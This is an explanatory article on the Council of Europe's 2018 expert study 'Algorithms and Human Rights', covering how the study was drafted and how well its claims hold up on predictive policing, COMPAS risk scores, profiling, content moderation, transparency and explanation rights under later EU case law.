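# The Council of Europe Study "Algorithms and Human Rights" (2017–2018)

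## How the study was commissioned and drafted, 2016–2017

The Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018) is an expert study of how automated data processing affects human rights, in settings from ranking search results to predicting crime. A committee of 13 academics, lawyers and officials wrote it in 2016 and 2017, and the Council published it in March 2018 under the reference DGI(2017)12. Its opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the organisation's official policy.

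The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, is separate from the European Union and had 47 member states when the study appeared. Its central treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, binds all of them, and the European Court of Human Rights rules on complaints that a state has broken it. The Committee of Ministers, in which every member government has a seat, makes the organisation's decisions. It can issue Recommendations, which advise member states but do not bind them. An expert study has even less formal authority, since governments do not have to agree on its contents.

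### Mandate and membership

In its mandate for the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI), an intergovernmental body, the Committee of Ministers asked for work in 2016 and 2017 on the human rights dimensions of automated data processing and on "possible regulatory implications". The ministers also set up a smaller expert committee under the CDMSI to do the work, the Committee of Experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET). An internet intermediary is a company that connects, hosts, indexes or ranks other people's content, such as a search engine or a social network. Under the terms of reference in the Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET)* (2015), the experts were to draft a Recommendation on intermediaries and prepare the study on algorithms.

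The terms of reference give no reason for pairing the study with the Recommendation. The closest thing to an explanation came a year later, in the Council of Europe's *11th meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society* (2016), where delegates linked the two because intermediaries perform editorial roles through algorithms, for instance when they assemble a newsfeed. The pairing influenced the study, which takes a large share of its examples from platforms and search engines, though it also discusses courts, police forces, employers and welfare offices.

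The CDMSI chose government representatives for seven of the 13 seats, and the Secretary General filled the other six with independent experts on freedom of expression, privacy and internet policy. At the first meeting, on 17 and 18 March 2016, the members elected Wolfgang Schulz, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, as chair. They made Ben Wagner, then director of the Centre for Internet and Human Rights at a university in Frankfurt an der Oder, rapporteur for the study, so he wrote the drafts for the others to discuss. No member had the title of engineer or computer scientist, although Wagner later moved to an institute for management information systems in Vienna. The members seem to have noticed this gap, since the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016) on that first session includes a call for more participation by intermediaries and the technical community.

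### Two drafts and four meetings

The experts began with a list of areas in which algorithms might affect rights: content filtering, search engines, discrimination, the fight against terrorism, profiling, surveillance, cloud providers, mobility and elections. In *Draft Report on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms*, dated 12 September, Wagner (2016) kept most of these areas and organised the first draft around them, with ten sections on fields of use. Wagner added insurance and credit scoring, the workplace, public services and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection), but left out mobility, naming it as one of several areas the draft could also have covered. The draft discussed human rights as such in only a few paragraphs near the front.

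In this draft, Wagner was wary of regulating algorithms but thought it possible. He called the claim that algorithms cannot be regulated "evidently false", because slot machine developers in Australia and New Zealand must submit their algorithms to a regulator before the machines reach customers. He feared that readers would take the draft as an argument for regulating the development of algorithms, and he rejected that reading. He wrote that interfering with people's freedom to study algorithms, or to build and try out new ones, "would itself be a grave infringement of human rights". It would also make it harder to learn how algorithms work. He added that many of the possible remedies suited only very large companies with near-monopolies, and could do harm if governments applied them to everyone.

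The first draft nevertheless ended with ten recommendations, eight of them for governments. It said governments should make every automated decision system in the public sector fully transparent, consider giving consumers a way to complain about unfair automated decisions, and hold people and organisations accountable for using such systems negligently. It also said governments should not restrict research on these systems or require intermediaries to use automated means to monitor everything they transmit or store. The other two recommendations were that intermediaries should tell users how far a decision to remove online content was automated, and that users should be able to challenge the decision.

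At their second meeting, on 29 and 30 September 2016, the experts discussed Wagner's case studies at length and wanted the case studies to identify "the concrete human rights at stake", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016). That winter, the CDMSI gave the draft its general support. According to the Council of Europe, CDMSI delegates also asked for a clearer scope, feedback from software designers, and an explanation of how a technique's function and complexity change its effect on rights.

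Wagner (2017), in *Study on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms*, reorganised the text around rights. The second draft, of 20 February, had eight sections: fair trial, privacy, expression, assembly and association, effective remedy, non-discrimination, social rights and access to public services, and free elections. Most of the old fields of use survived as examples under these headings. Predictive policing moved from crime prevention to fair trial, and search engines were now discussed under privacy, expression and discrimination. Organising the study by rights lets a government's lawyers compare a practice with obligations the state already has, instead of only showing where algorithms are in use.

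The later draft shortened the conclusions and dropped all ten recommendations, leaving only advice that policy-makers learn more about automated decision-making in their own countries and make sure that existing laws dealt effectively with its effects. It moved the warning about software development into the conclusions and softened it, saying that interference with developers "could constitute in itself a violation" of their freedoms, where the first draft had said "would". Wagner still advised "extreme care" over any direct regulation of code.

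The experts backed the new structure at their third meeting, on 27 and 28 March 2017, but asked for additions, according to the Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 3rd meeting* (2017). They wanted the study to mention possible benefits for human rights, give more concrete examples of problematic practices and reflect on effects that nobody yet fully understood. They also agreed to add adaptability to the main characteristics of algorithms. Wagner had named adaptability in February but had not given it a section. On recommendations, they decided that the study should bring the most important challenges to the CDMSI's attention and formulate policy objectives, but should not develop "normative provisions".

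Six months later the experts went somewhat further. Wagner had delivered the chapters on regulation and conclusions at the end of August, and the experts worked through them on 18 and 19 September. According to the Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 4th meeting* (2017), they agreed to close with "concrete proposals for action by member states" and to suggest further work by the Council of Europe towards standard-setting instruments. This did not fully reverse the March decision, because the experts still left the writing of norms to others. But the study would again give states a list of actions, and it would also ask the Council of Europe for new instruments, which neither earlier draft had done.

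Outsiders had less opportunity to comment on the study than on its companion text, the draft Recommendation on intermediaries. The CDMSI opened the draft Recommendation to public consultation over the summer of 2017 and received 23 sets of detailed comments. The Council of Europe reported no public consultation on the study. Facebook had sent someone to the second meeting, but the 2017 attendance lists include no platform companies.

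The CDMSI dealt with both texts between 5 and 8 December 2017. According to the Council of Europe's *13th meeting of Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2017), delegates approved the draft Recommendation and sent it to the Committee of Ministers for possible adoption. They only "took note" of the study, but brought it to the ministers' attention and left the follow-up to a new expert committee, MSI-AUT. So governments received the study without endorsing it, which is consistent with the disclaimer published with it.

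### Definition and scope

All three versions of the study start from the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's definition of algorithms as "encoded procedures for transforming input data into a desired output". This definition is very broad, and Gillespie adds that an algorithm need not be software. MSI-NET therefore limited the study to digital algorithms that affect the public at large, and mainly to those that make or prepare decisions with implications for human rights. The study excludes algorithms that run a production line or perform similar routine tasks.

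The committee identifies three characteristics of algorithms that matter most for human rights. The first is automation. Computing systems replace people because they are faster and handle more cases, and in many settings because people hope they will make fewer errors. But people find the resulting decisions hard to predict and to explain afterwards.

Data analysis means searching large data sets for correlations, often without any claim about causes. The final text goes well beyond the February draft on this subject. The committee notes that bias may be in the data, where inspecting the algorithm alone will not find it, so an assessment has to examine both. Designers also choose which training data to use and how to respond to false positives.

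Adaptability, which was added late, refers to systems that derive new decision rules from data through machine learning. Such systems may reach solutions that no human can understand, and if an operator cannot predict what a system will do, it is harder to decide who should be held responsible for the result.

From there the committee reaches its most general claim, that scrutiny should focus on "the decision-making processes around algorithms" and not the algorithms themselves. A mathematical construct harms nobody until someone applies it to people. One example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from search queries and predicted far less accurately than its promoters had claimed. In February 2017 Wagner had attributed this kind of failure to how people perceive and interpret results. The final version adds the design of the algorithm as a cause, which is an improvement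 because the claim could otherwise excuse the people who build a bad system.

The final text is less consistent about opacity, and does not settle whether it is a design choice or comes with the technique. In the passage on social context, the committee calls opacity "not technically necessary, but rather a frequent design choice". Yet a page earlier, under adaptability, it expects deep learning to produce more systems that people cannot understand as they would a mechanical machine, and reports considerable debate over how far they can be made intelligible. A regulator can ask a company to change a design choice, but if opacity comes with the technique, the regulator may have to decide whether the technique is acceptable at all for a given purpose.

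The study examines the whole decision process, which is also why it treats semi-automated decisions, in which a person has the last word, much like fully automated ones. In the first draft, this was little more than a working assumption. Wagner noted in a footnote that EU data protection law distinguishes between the two, but said he would follow earlier Council of Europe work in not doing so. The argument for treating them alike first appeared in the second draft.

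A social network moderator may have to decide whether to remove a post after an algorithm has prepared the decision. A moderator who lacks the time, context or skills to judge the individual case will probably "rubber stamp" what the algorithm proposed. A human being has then formally made the decision, but nobody has weighed the case or can later give the user a reasoned explanation for the removal. This weakens the right to an effective remedy, because it is difficult to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. If a law covers only fully automated decisions, a company could also escape it by placing a hurried employee at the end of the process.

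The evidence for the argument is fairly thin. The committee gives no figure for how often moderators defer to software, and its wording became more cautious between versions, changing from a claim that a human being "will often" rubber-stamp to a claim that one "may often be led to" do so. The Council of Europe study's section on remedies uses press reports that moderators work under considerable time pressure and with minimal instructions, which gives the argument some support. The committee also overstates its case in saying that a human being will be unable to give a reasoned argument in either kind of process. A moderator with enough time and the full context could surely do so, and the same chapter describes the tacit knowledge that lets people notice when a rule does not suit a case it covers. The example therefore supports the narrower conclusion that human review is a safeguard only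 where the reviewer is in a position to disagree with the machine.

The committee did not present the study as comprehensive. It left big data, machine learning, artificial intelligence and the Internet of Things for more detailed research, although machine learning is central to the study's account of adaptability. The study's coverage of rights is also uneven. The introduction includes the right to life among the rights at stake and raises the question of what a self-driving vehicle should do when it is about to crash, but none of the eight sections on particular rights covers the right to life. Autonomous weapons have no section of their own either, although Wagner had cited an article on banning them in the first draft. Freedom of thought also has no section, although it was invoked in both drafts on behalf of the people who write software.

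## What the study found about fair trial, privacy, expression and discrimination

The study's sections on particular rights describe how an algorithm could interfere with each right. The committee drew on academic papers, court judgments, press reports and briefings by campaign groups, and ran no experiments of its own. Most of the mechanisms it described are still plausible, but the evidence it gave for them is weaker, and in a few places the source does not support the claim.

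### Fair trial

The committee saw risks in criminal justice under three articles of the European Convention. Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing and the presumption of innocence, Article 5 protects against arbitrary detention, and Article 7 forbids punishment without law. The committee's main example was predictive policing, in which software uses past records to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it. Police databases contain only the crimes that officers noticed and recorded. If officers patrol one district more heavily than another, its residents will have more entries for the same behaviour. The software then predicts more crime there, so police send more patrols, which produce more entries. The committee added that police may not recognise a prejudice once it is part of a program they regard as neutral.

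One of the study's sources, Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), tested this directly by running a policing algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have led police to target Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups had similar levels of drug use. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a simulation of one American city, and the committee admitted that it did not know how common such decisions were in practice.

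The legal argument is weaker. The committee did not explain how Article 7 would apply to a forecast, and the judgments it cited on equality of arms (the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its case) did not concern software. An argument based on secrecy would have been stronger, because a defendant can hardly challenge a calculation that neither side in the courtroom has seen. COMPAS, a risk score used in many American courts, is based on 137 questions, and its developer does not disclose how it calculates the score from the answers, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*.

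The committee also feared that overworked judges would hand decisions to tools designed only to support them. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026) reports that, in research so far, judges often override risk scores, which have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Nearly all of that research is American, and it contains little evidence on whether judges override the right scores.

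The only accuracy figure the committee gave for judicial software was 79%, for a program that predicted judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The committee called this rate "relatively low" and concluded that it was premature to imagine such systems replacing judges. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues reported the figure in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016). They trained a classifier on the words and topics in 584 cases about torture, fair trial and private life. The court had found violations in half of them, so guessing would have scored 50%.

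The program predicted outcomes that the Court had already decided, using published judgments with the section announcing the outcome removed. The Court itself had written the account of the facts in those judgments, and Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that it might word the facts to fit the result. They described the judgments as a crude proxy for the applications, which they could not obtain. They also had no access to the cases that fail at the first stage. In 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and delivered 891 judgments on the merits.

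Later researchers found further problems. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues write in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* that the training text still contained some of the Court's arguments referring to the outcome, which inflated the score. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports complaints that the sample was small and the work hard to reproduce, and that similar methods did worse on larger datasets. The models in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions made by the European Court* (2019) reached 68.83% with a realistic mix of cases.

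Changing the input makes an even larger difference. The Court publishes summaries of some pending cases, often years before it decides them, and a forecaster could use these. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, describe a model with an F1 score of 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments and only 0.64 on facts available beforehand. (The F1 score combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.) Only 12 of the 171 papers they reviewed used data suitable for forecasting.

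Tests of newer language models have not settled the matter. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, the facts of 22 freedom of expression cases, again taken from finished judgments. Its answers matched the Court's rulings in 77% to 82% of the cases, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%, only one case fewer than the best result.

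The committee was therefore right to be cautious, and 79% overstated what the software could do, but the committee's reasoning was less sound. If 79% is a problem because it is too low, a higher score would remove the objection, and Medvedeva and McBride mention a paper that reports 98% for Strasbourg judgments. They think humans should be responsible for judging, whatever the score.

### Discrimination and the dispute over risk scores

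Article 14 prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the other rights in the European Convention. The committee distinguished direct discrimination, where someone decides on the basis of a protected trait such as race or sex, from indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage without justification. It thought software might be better than people at avoiding direct discrimination, since an interviewer cannot help noticing an applicant's age or skin colour. It was more worried about proxies, which are variables that correlate with a protected trait closely enough to stand in for it.

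A hypothetical example shows how a proxy works. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from members of a protected group, and its software rejects everyone from one postcode. That postcode is home to 90% of the group's applicants and 10% of the rest, so the software rejects 180 of the 200 group members and 80 of the other 800 applicants. Group members make up 20% of applicants but 69% of rejections, even though group membership was never an input. If the lender deleted group membership from its records, the decisions would stay the same, but the lender could no longer compare rejection rates for group members and other applicants. The difference in rates alone does not make the rule unlawful, because the lender may be able to justify the rule, for instance by showing that the postcode predicts default and that no less harmful criterion would work as well.

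Real risk scores have the same problem. They do not use race as an input, but they typically use age, and Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. Leaving a trait out can also hurt the group the omission was meant to protect. In the data analysed in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men with the same rating, so the rating exaggerated the women's risk.

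ProPublica, an American news organisation, did this analysis in 2016 with records from Broward County, Florida. It obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". A false positive is a person with a higher-risk score who was not arrested again, and a false negative is a person with a low score who was arrested again.

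| ProPublica's results | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positives, among people with no new arrest | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negatives, among people with a new arrest | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| New arrests among people rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The committee used ProPublica's analysis twice and got it wrong the first time. In the section on fair trial, it wrote that many American states require prediction software for parole decisions, and that an investigation of "this software" had found bias against Black people. But ProPublica had discarded all parole and probation scores, because Broward County mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, so its results don't measure how well any parole tool works. Sixteen pages later, in the section on discrimination, the committee correctly connected the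 analysis with bail.

It also left out the reply from Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, now called equivant. Northpointe said that ProPublica's error rates ignored the different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. The company defended COMPAS in its summary of that reply, *Response to ProPublica*, on grounds of "predictive parity", meaning that a given rating should be about equally reliable for both groups. The two figures in the last row of the table are close, which supports this defence.

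Both sides had calculated something real, and mathematicians soon showed why the results conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved versions of the same result. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can satisfy all the common fairness measures at once. Chouldechova's version follows from an identity that holds for any group:

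false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate and v is the share of people rated higher-risk who reoffend. Suppose v had been 61% and the false negative rate 37.4% for both groups, which are the averages in ProPublica's COMPAS data. The base rates in the table would still produce false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. To close that gap, the developer would have to make v or the false negative rate differ between the groups.

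The proof does not establish which measure a court should prefer. A judge reading a score wants to know how reliable it is, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about the false positive rate. The proof also does not refute the committee's best point, that a record of rearrests may itself result from racial bias. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are wrong, and a score can satisfy the developer's test on those records while overstating Black defendants' risk.

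ProPublica's data mistakenly included some reoffenders who should have fallen outside the two-year window, which raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the corrected rate at 36.2%, but finds little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still holds.

The committee had a weaker legal basis for discussing social rights, because the European Convention contains few of them. For employees, it relied mostly on the rights to privacy and expression. It raised concerns about automated hiring, monitoring of staff messages, and customer ratings that workers find hard to contest because they look objective. It acknowledged that human recruiters discriminate too. Its best example from public services was research on the profiling of unemployed people in Poland, where rules that applicants could not see influenced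 what help they received. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the scheme in 2019.

### Privacy

Article 8 protects private and family life, and the Court has long applied it to personal data. Companies and public bodies build profiles from browsing histories, search queries and phone sensors, then use them to choose adverts or to assess people who apply for insurance or a job. A person may have agreed to each act of collection without knowing what someone could infer by combining the results. The Council of Europe study calls such inferences "baby data", because two harmless facts can "breed" when a company compares them with a much larger data set. This weakens consent as a safeguard, since people cannot meaningfully agree to inferences they cannot foresee.

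The committee's evidence was a Stanford news item about *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. The researchers predicted the personality of Facebook users from the pages the users had liked, and compared the predictions with the users' own answers to a questionnaire. The correlation was 0.56, against 0.49 for judgments by the users' friends. This confirms that trivial data can reveal something personal, but with a correlation of 0.56, many predictions about individuals will still be wrong. Those mistakes matter less in advertising, which addresses thousands of people at once, than in hiring, where an employer may reject an applicant because of a single prediction.

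The committee's main objection to profiling was that data loses its context when someone reuses it. If a phone records that its owner is often out at three in the morning, an insurer who buys the record might infer a risky lifestyle, though the owner could be a nurse who works nights. Search engines can cause similar harm by gathering incomplete or outdated facts about a person in one place. The committee gave no figures on how often insurers or employers use data this way.

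The study had better support for its claim that people were losing control over the collection of their data. Research at Berkeley in 2012 had found that as more users deleted their cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, companies increasingly turned to tracking methods that users cannot see. These methods are also harder to refuse. One of them is digital fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its combination of settings.

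### Expression and assembly

Article 10 protects the right to receive information as well as to impart it, so a ranking algorithm can affect this right without removing any content. Few people see a page that a search engine places far down its list. The committee also discussed filter bubbles, in which personalised feeds show people mostly what they already agree with. It described the European evidence for them as "mixed" and noted that people usually get their information from several sources. Twelve pages later, when discussing elections, it was less careful. It wrote that filter bubbles can have "momentous effects" on democracy, but conceded that their actual influence was hard to determine.

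The evidence on echo chambers is still mixed. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann et al., 2025) examined 129 studies and found that the results depended heavily on the method. Researchers who analysed whom people interact with on social media tended to find echo chambers, while those who surveyed people about all their sources of news often did not.

There is now better evidence that ranking can change opinions, whether or not it creates a filter bubble. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made users' views on some political questions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following accounts they had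 found through the algorithm. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. These findings support the committee's general concern about ranking more than its specific concern about isolation.

The committee's argument about content removal mainly concerned the role of the state. Under Article 10, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. If a government merely urges a platform to delete "extremist" material, the platform can remove posts that the government had no power to ban, and the user has no official decision to challenge. In its draft Recommendation, attached to a Council of Europe meeting report, the committee advised governments not to bypass the safeguards of a legal procedure by approaching companies informally.

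Its main example was the unit that the EU police agency, Europol, set up in July 2015 to report extremist content to platforms. Europol said that in the first year the unit processed more than 11,000 messages on 31 platforms in eight languages, and that the platforms removed 91.4% of the content. Statewatch's *Report on the first year of the Internet Referral Unit* quotes a Europol report that called the scheme "a voluntary arrangement" in which companies make the final decision. The committee objected that some of the material broke a platform's terms of service but was not necessarily illegal.

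The 91.4% figure shows that companies usually did what Europol suggested, but not how much of the removed material was lawful. The referrals were also not fully automated, though Europol was taking steps in that direction. The example is therefore evidence of informal state influence, but it provides little evidence about errors by algorithms. Europol still refers material to companies. In a more recent campaign, it referred 17,298 links to audio propaganda on 40 platforms, and the companies removed 77% of the content after checking it against their terms of service, according to TechNadu's *Over 1,100 Hours of Terrorist Audio Propaganda Found in 17,000 URLs*.

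The committee's claim that algorithms cannot detect irony is out of date, since current language models often can. Its prediction that automated filtering would remove lawful speech is better supported. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, estimated that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month might have been mistakes, and blamed the complexity of its systems. Meta was announcing looser rules at the time, which gave it a reason to stress its errors, and its estimate covered human as well as automated decisions. Even so, it was removing millions of items a day, so that error rate would affect a great many posts.

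The committee overstated the Court's case law on users' comments. Citing *MTE and Index.hu v. Hungary* (2016), it wrote that "any obligation to filter or remove certain types of comments" places an excessive burden on a platform, but the judgment is narrower. Hungarian courts had held an industry body and a news portal liable for vulgar comments about a property company, reasoning that anyone who allows unfiltered comments must expect some to be unlawful. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10 and said that this approach required "excessive and impracticable forethought". It also stressed that the comments, though offensive, were not hate speech or threats.

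That distinction mattered because of *Delfi v. Estonia*, decided by the Court's Grand Chamber in 2015. A large commercial news portal had left hateful and threatening comments online for about six weeks, until the target complained. The Court accepted that Estonia could hold the portal liable, even though it removed the comments on the day of the complaint. The committee's broad reading was therefore already wrong in 2018. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the Grand Chamber went further and accepted the conviction of a local politician who had failed to delete other people's anti-Muslim comments from his public Facebook page. States can require some operators to remove clearly unlawful comments, but what they may demand depends on the content, the operator and the steps it took. Neither judgment gives states unrestricted power to impose general monitoring, which the committee also opposed.

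Under Article 11, on assembly and association, the committee warned that police could use online data to identify protesters, and perhaps arrest them before they gathered. It had little evidence for either, and presented the early arrests as a theoretical possibility. The Court later found violations of Articles 8 and 10 in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), where Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify and find a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest in the metro.

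The committee's discussion of elections, which Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 protects, relied on a Facebook experiment from the American midterms of November 2010. Some users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, found that these users were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no message. They estimated that the experiment produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through friends, 340,000 in total. The committee wrote of 60,000 voters and "an additional" 340,000, which counts the first group twice. It also wrote that Facebook told users how their friends had voted, but the message showed only that those friends had voted. The experiment raised turnout and did not test whether anyone changed their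 choice of candidate. A platform could still favour one side by sending reminders only to that side's supporters, but Bond and colleagues sent theirs to nearly every adult American who used Facebook that day.

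## What the study advised on regulation

Chapter IV of the Council of Europe study begins with algorithms that governments already regulated. The most detailed example, kept from the first draft, is the Australian and New Zealand slot machine rules, which required software to be "fair, secure and auditable". One rule set an upper limit of 15 on a game's nominal standard deviation, a measure of how widely payouts spread around their average. Another prescribed the cryptographic method for verifying the machine's software. The committee also mentioned British licences for gambling equipment and EU technical standards for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Under a German law, companies could use a predicted probability to decide on a contract only if they had calculated it with a scientifically proven statistical method.

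### Licensing and restraint

The committee compared these schemes to quality control in manufacturing, where experts know the field and the standard a product has to meet. It doubted that the method would work in all the changing areas of life in which people use algorithms. A regulator can calculate the spread of a slot machine's payouts and compare it with the limit of 15, but has no comparable number for judging whether a news feed gives readers a fair picture of politics or whether a welfare office has ranked its applicants justly. The German rule fits this argument less well, because it set no numerical limit and covered more than one kind of product. The committee did not discuss whether rules of that type could work more widely than licensing.

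The committee also worried about how governments would use such powers. A British police unit for child protection had demanded that Facebook offer the unit's button to all users by default. The attempt failed, but the committee expected more such demands if states began to define how large platforms' algorithms work.

The committee recommended "regulatory restraint" for the time being, with transparency and accountability as first steps. It argued that regulation could itself interfere with human rights, and that regulators might not yet know enough to write good standards. In the February draft, Wagner had called direct regulation the approach "most likely to exacerbate problems". The final text drops that sentence and accepts that general, technology-neutral rules would have to accompany the new standards.

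A lack of expertise is a poor reason to wait unless someone uses the time to acquire it, and the committee itself complained that states were unwilling to fund data protection authorities properly. The political setting has also changed since 2017, when the governments the committee was advising had hardly any AI rules. After a consultation in November 2025, the Council of Europe reported that its Commissioner for Human Rights was warning against a push to roll back such rules in the name of competitiveness.

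### Effective transparency

The committee thought it unlikely that companies would publish their source code, which they regard as proprietary. It asked instead for "effective transparency", meaning disclosures that make a system easier to understand. A company could reveal the variables its system uses, the goal it optimises for, its training data, the amount and type of data it processes, and the average and standard deviation of its results. The committee warned that disclosing more could defeat the purpose.

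Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants and discloses that the software optimises for uninterrupted years of service. An applicant who has taken a career break can then see why she might rank low, which she could hardly learn from thousands of lines of code. She would learn less from average results, unless the employer published them separately for men and women. The committee did not ask for such a breakdown, although differences like those ProPublica found in COMPAS scores may not show up in an overall average.

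The committee considered several objections, including that companies change their algorithms often, in Google's case hundreds of times a year. This is a stronger argument against publishing code than against publishing goals and variables, which probably change more slowly.

Another objection to disclosure is that people who know the rules can manipulate their results. The German credit agency SCHUFA used this argument in 2018, when campaigners asked people to send in their SCHUFA records to expose its scoring formula. According to the trade journal Kreditwesen, SCHUFA said that disclosure would encourage fraud, and asked who except a manipulator would want to know the details. A person with a low score who suspects a mistake would want to know them too. The harm from manipulation depends on the variable, since people who raise their scores by paying bills on time become better customers,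 while concealing a debt only misleads the lender.

The committee mentioned zero-knowledge proofs as a possible technical solution to the problem of trade secrets. They let a company prove that its software has a certain property without revealing the software. For example, a lender might prove that it applied the same rule to every applicant. But someone must first define the property precisely, and "fair" has no agreed mathematical definition, so this approach has the same difficulty as licensing.

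Machine learning raises the most serious objection. The committee admitted that even the complete source code may not be enough, and that people would need an explanation of how the system produced its results. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier remark that opacity is often a design choice. The remark is true of secrecy about goals, data and test results. But if a system has learned millions of numerical weights from data, nobody can read the reasons for a decision from the code, even if the company hides nothing.

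Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's current Commissioner for Human Rights, has called it "unacceptable" for technology companies to claim that their algorithms are too complicated to understand, according to Computer Weekly's *Governments urged to step up enforcement of big tech*. He also wants continuous testing for compliance with human rights. That seems the more practical demand, because a tester can compare a system's inputs and outputs without understanding its weights.

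### The right to an explanation

The committee looked to data protection law for help. It cited plans to modernise the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. The modernised treaty would let people learn the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them. The committee also cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018, two months after the study appeared. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Scholars disagreed over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result, and the committee left the question open.

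German courts had already dealt with a similar dispute under older law. A woman at first could not get finance for a car because the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information about her. On 28 January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA had to disclose which data it had stored and used, but not how it weighted them or with which groups it compared her. Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner objected in *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014) that people can exercise their rights only if they know how a company evaluates their data. A paper printed by the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes how credit agencies kept weights and comparison groups secret, as the ruling allowed. The Council of Europe committee cited the ruling in a footnote as evidence that the law protected algorithms as business secrets.

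The EU's Court of Justice, which is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg, has since changed the legal position considerably. In case C-634/21, SCHUFA, it had to decide whether a credit score counts as an automated decision when a bank, not the agency, grants or refuses the loan. The judges held that it does if the agency's clients give the score "a determining role", according to the Court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The GDPR prohibits such decisions, with exceptions. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by having a second company formally take the decision, which is much like having a hurried employee approve an automated result.

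Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The information she later received from the credit agency suggested that her credit was very good. The judges held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to an authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges did not refer to the study in their reasoning, but their position is close to the committee's idea of effective transparency.

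Two months later a German court set out what such an explanation could contain. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to several banks for small consumer loans, and all had refused. The regional court ordered the credit agency to state, for each item of data it had used, what her score would have been without it. If several similar items made no difference individually, the agency had to remove them all together and report the result. For example, if either of two unpaid bills is enough to lower a score from 92 to 78, removing just one leaves the score at 78, which would suggest that neither mattered. Their effect appears only when both are removed.

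To comply, the agency only has to run its calculation again without some of the data. The method can therefore work for machine learning too, although it may miss the effects of overlapping kinds of data. The court also awarded the woman €3,000 in damages and rejected the trade secrecy defence. However, it was a court of first instance, and another German court accepted that defence in a similar case.

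These rulings answer much of what the committee left open, but they concern EU law, which does not bind Council of Europe members such as Turkey. The right they interpret is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a moderator or official gives a computer's suggestion some independent thought.

### Accountability and remedies

The committee defined accountability as a duty to justify harm or compensate for it, and argued that only someone with a degree of control can bear this duty. Control over algorithms is often divided. Developers may not know how customers will use their software, and customers may not understand how it works. The committee asked whether the law should hold developers liable, extend product liability to software, or make the buyer responsible, but it did not choose. It was firmer on human rights, making whoever operates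 the system responsible for ensuring basic standards and rejecting greater efficiency as an excuse.

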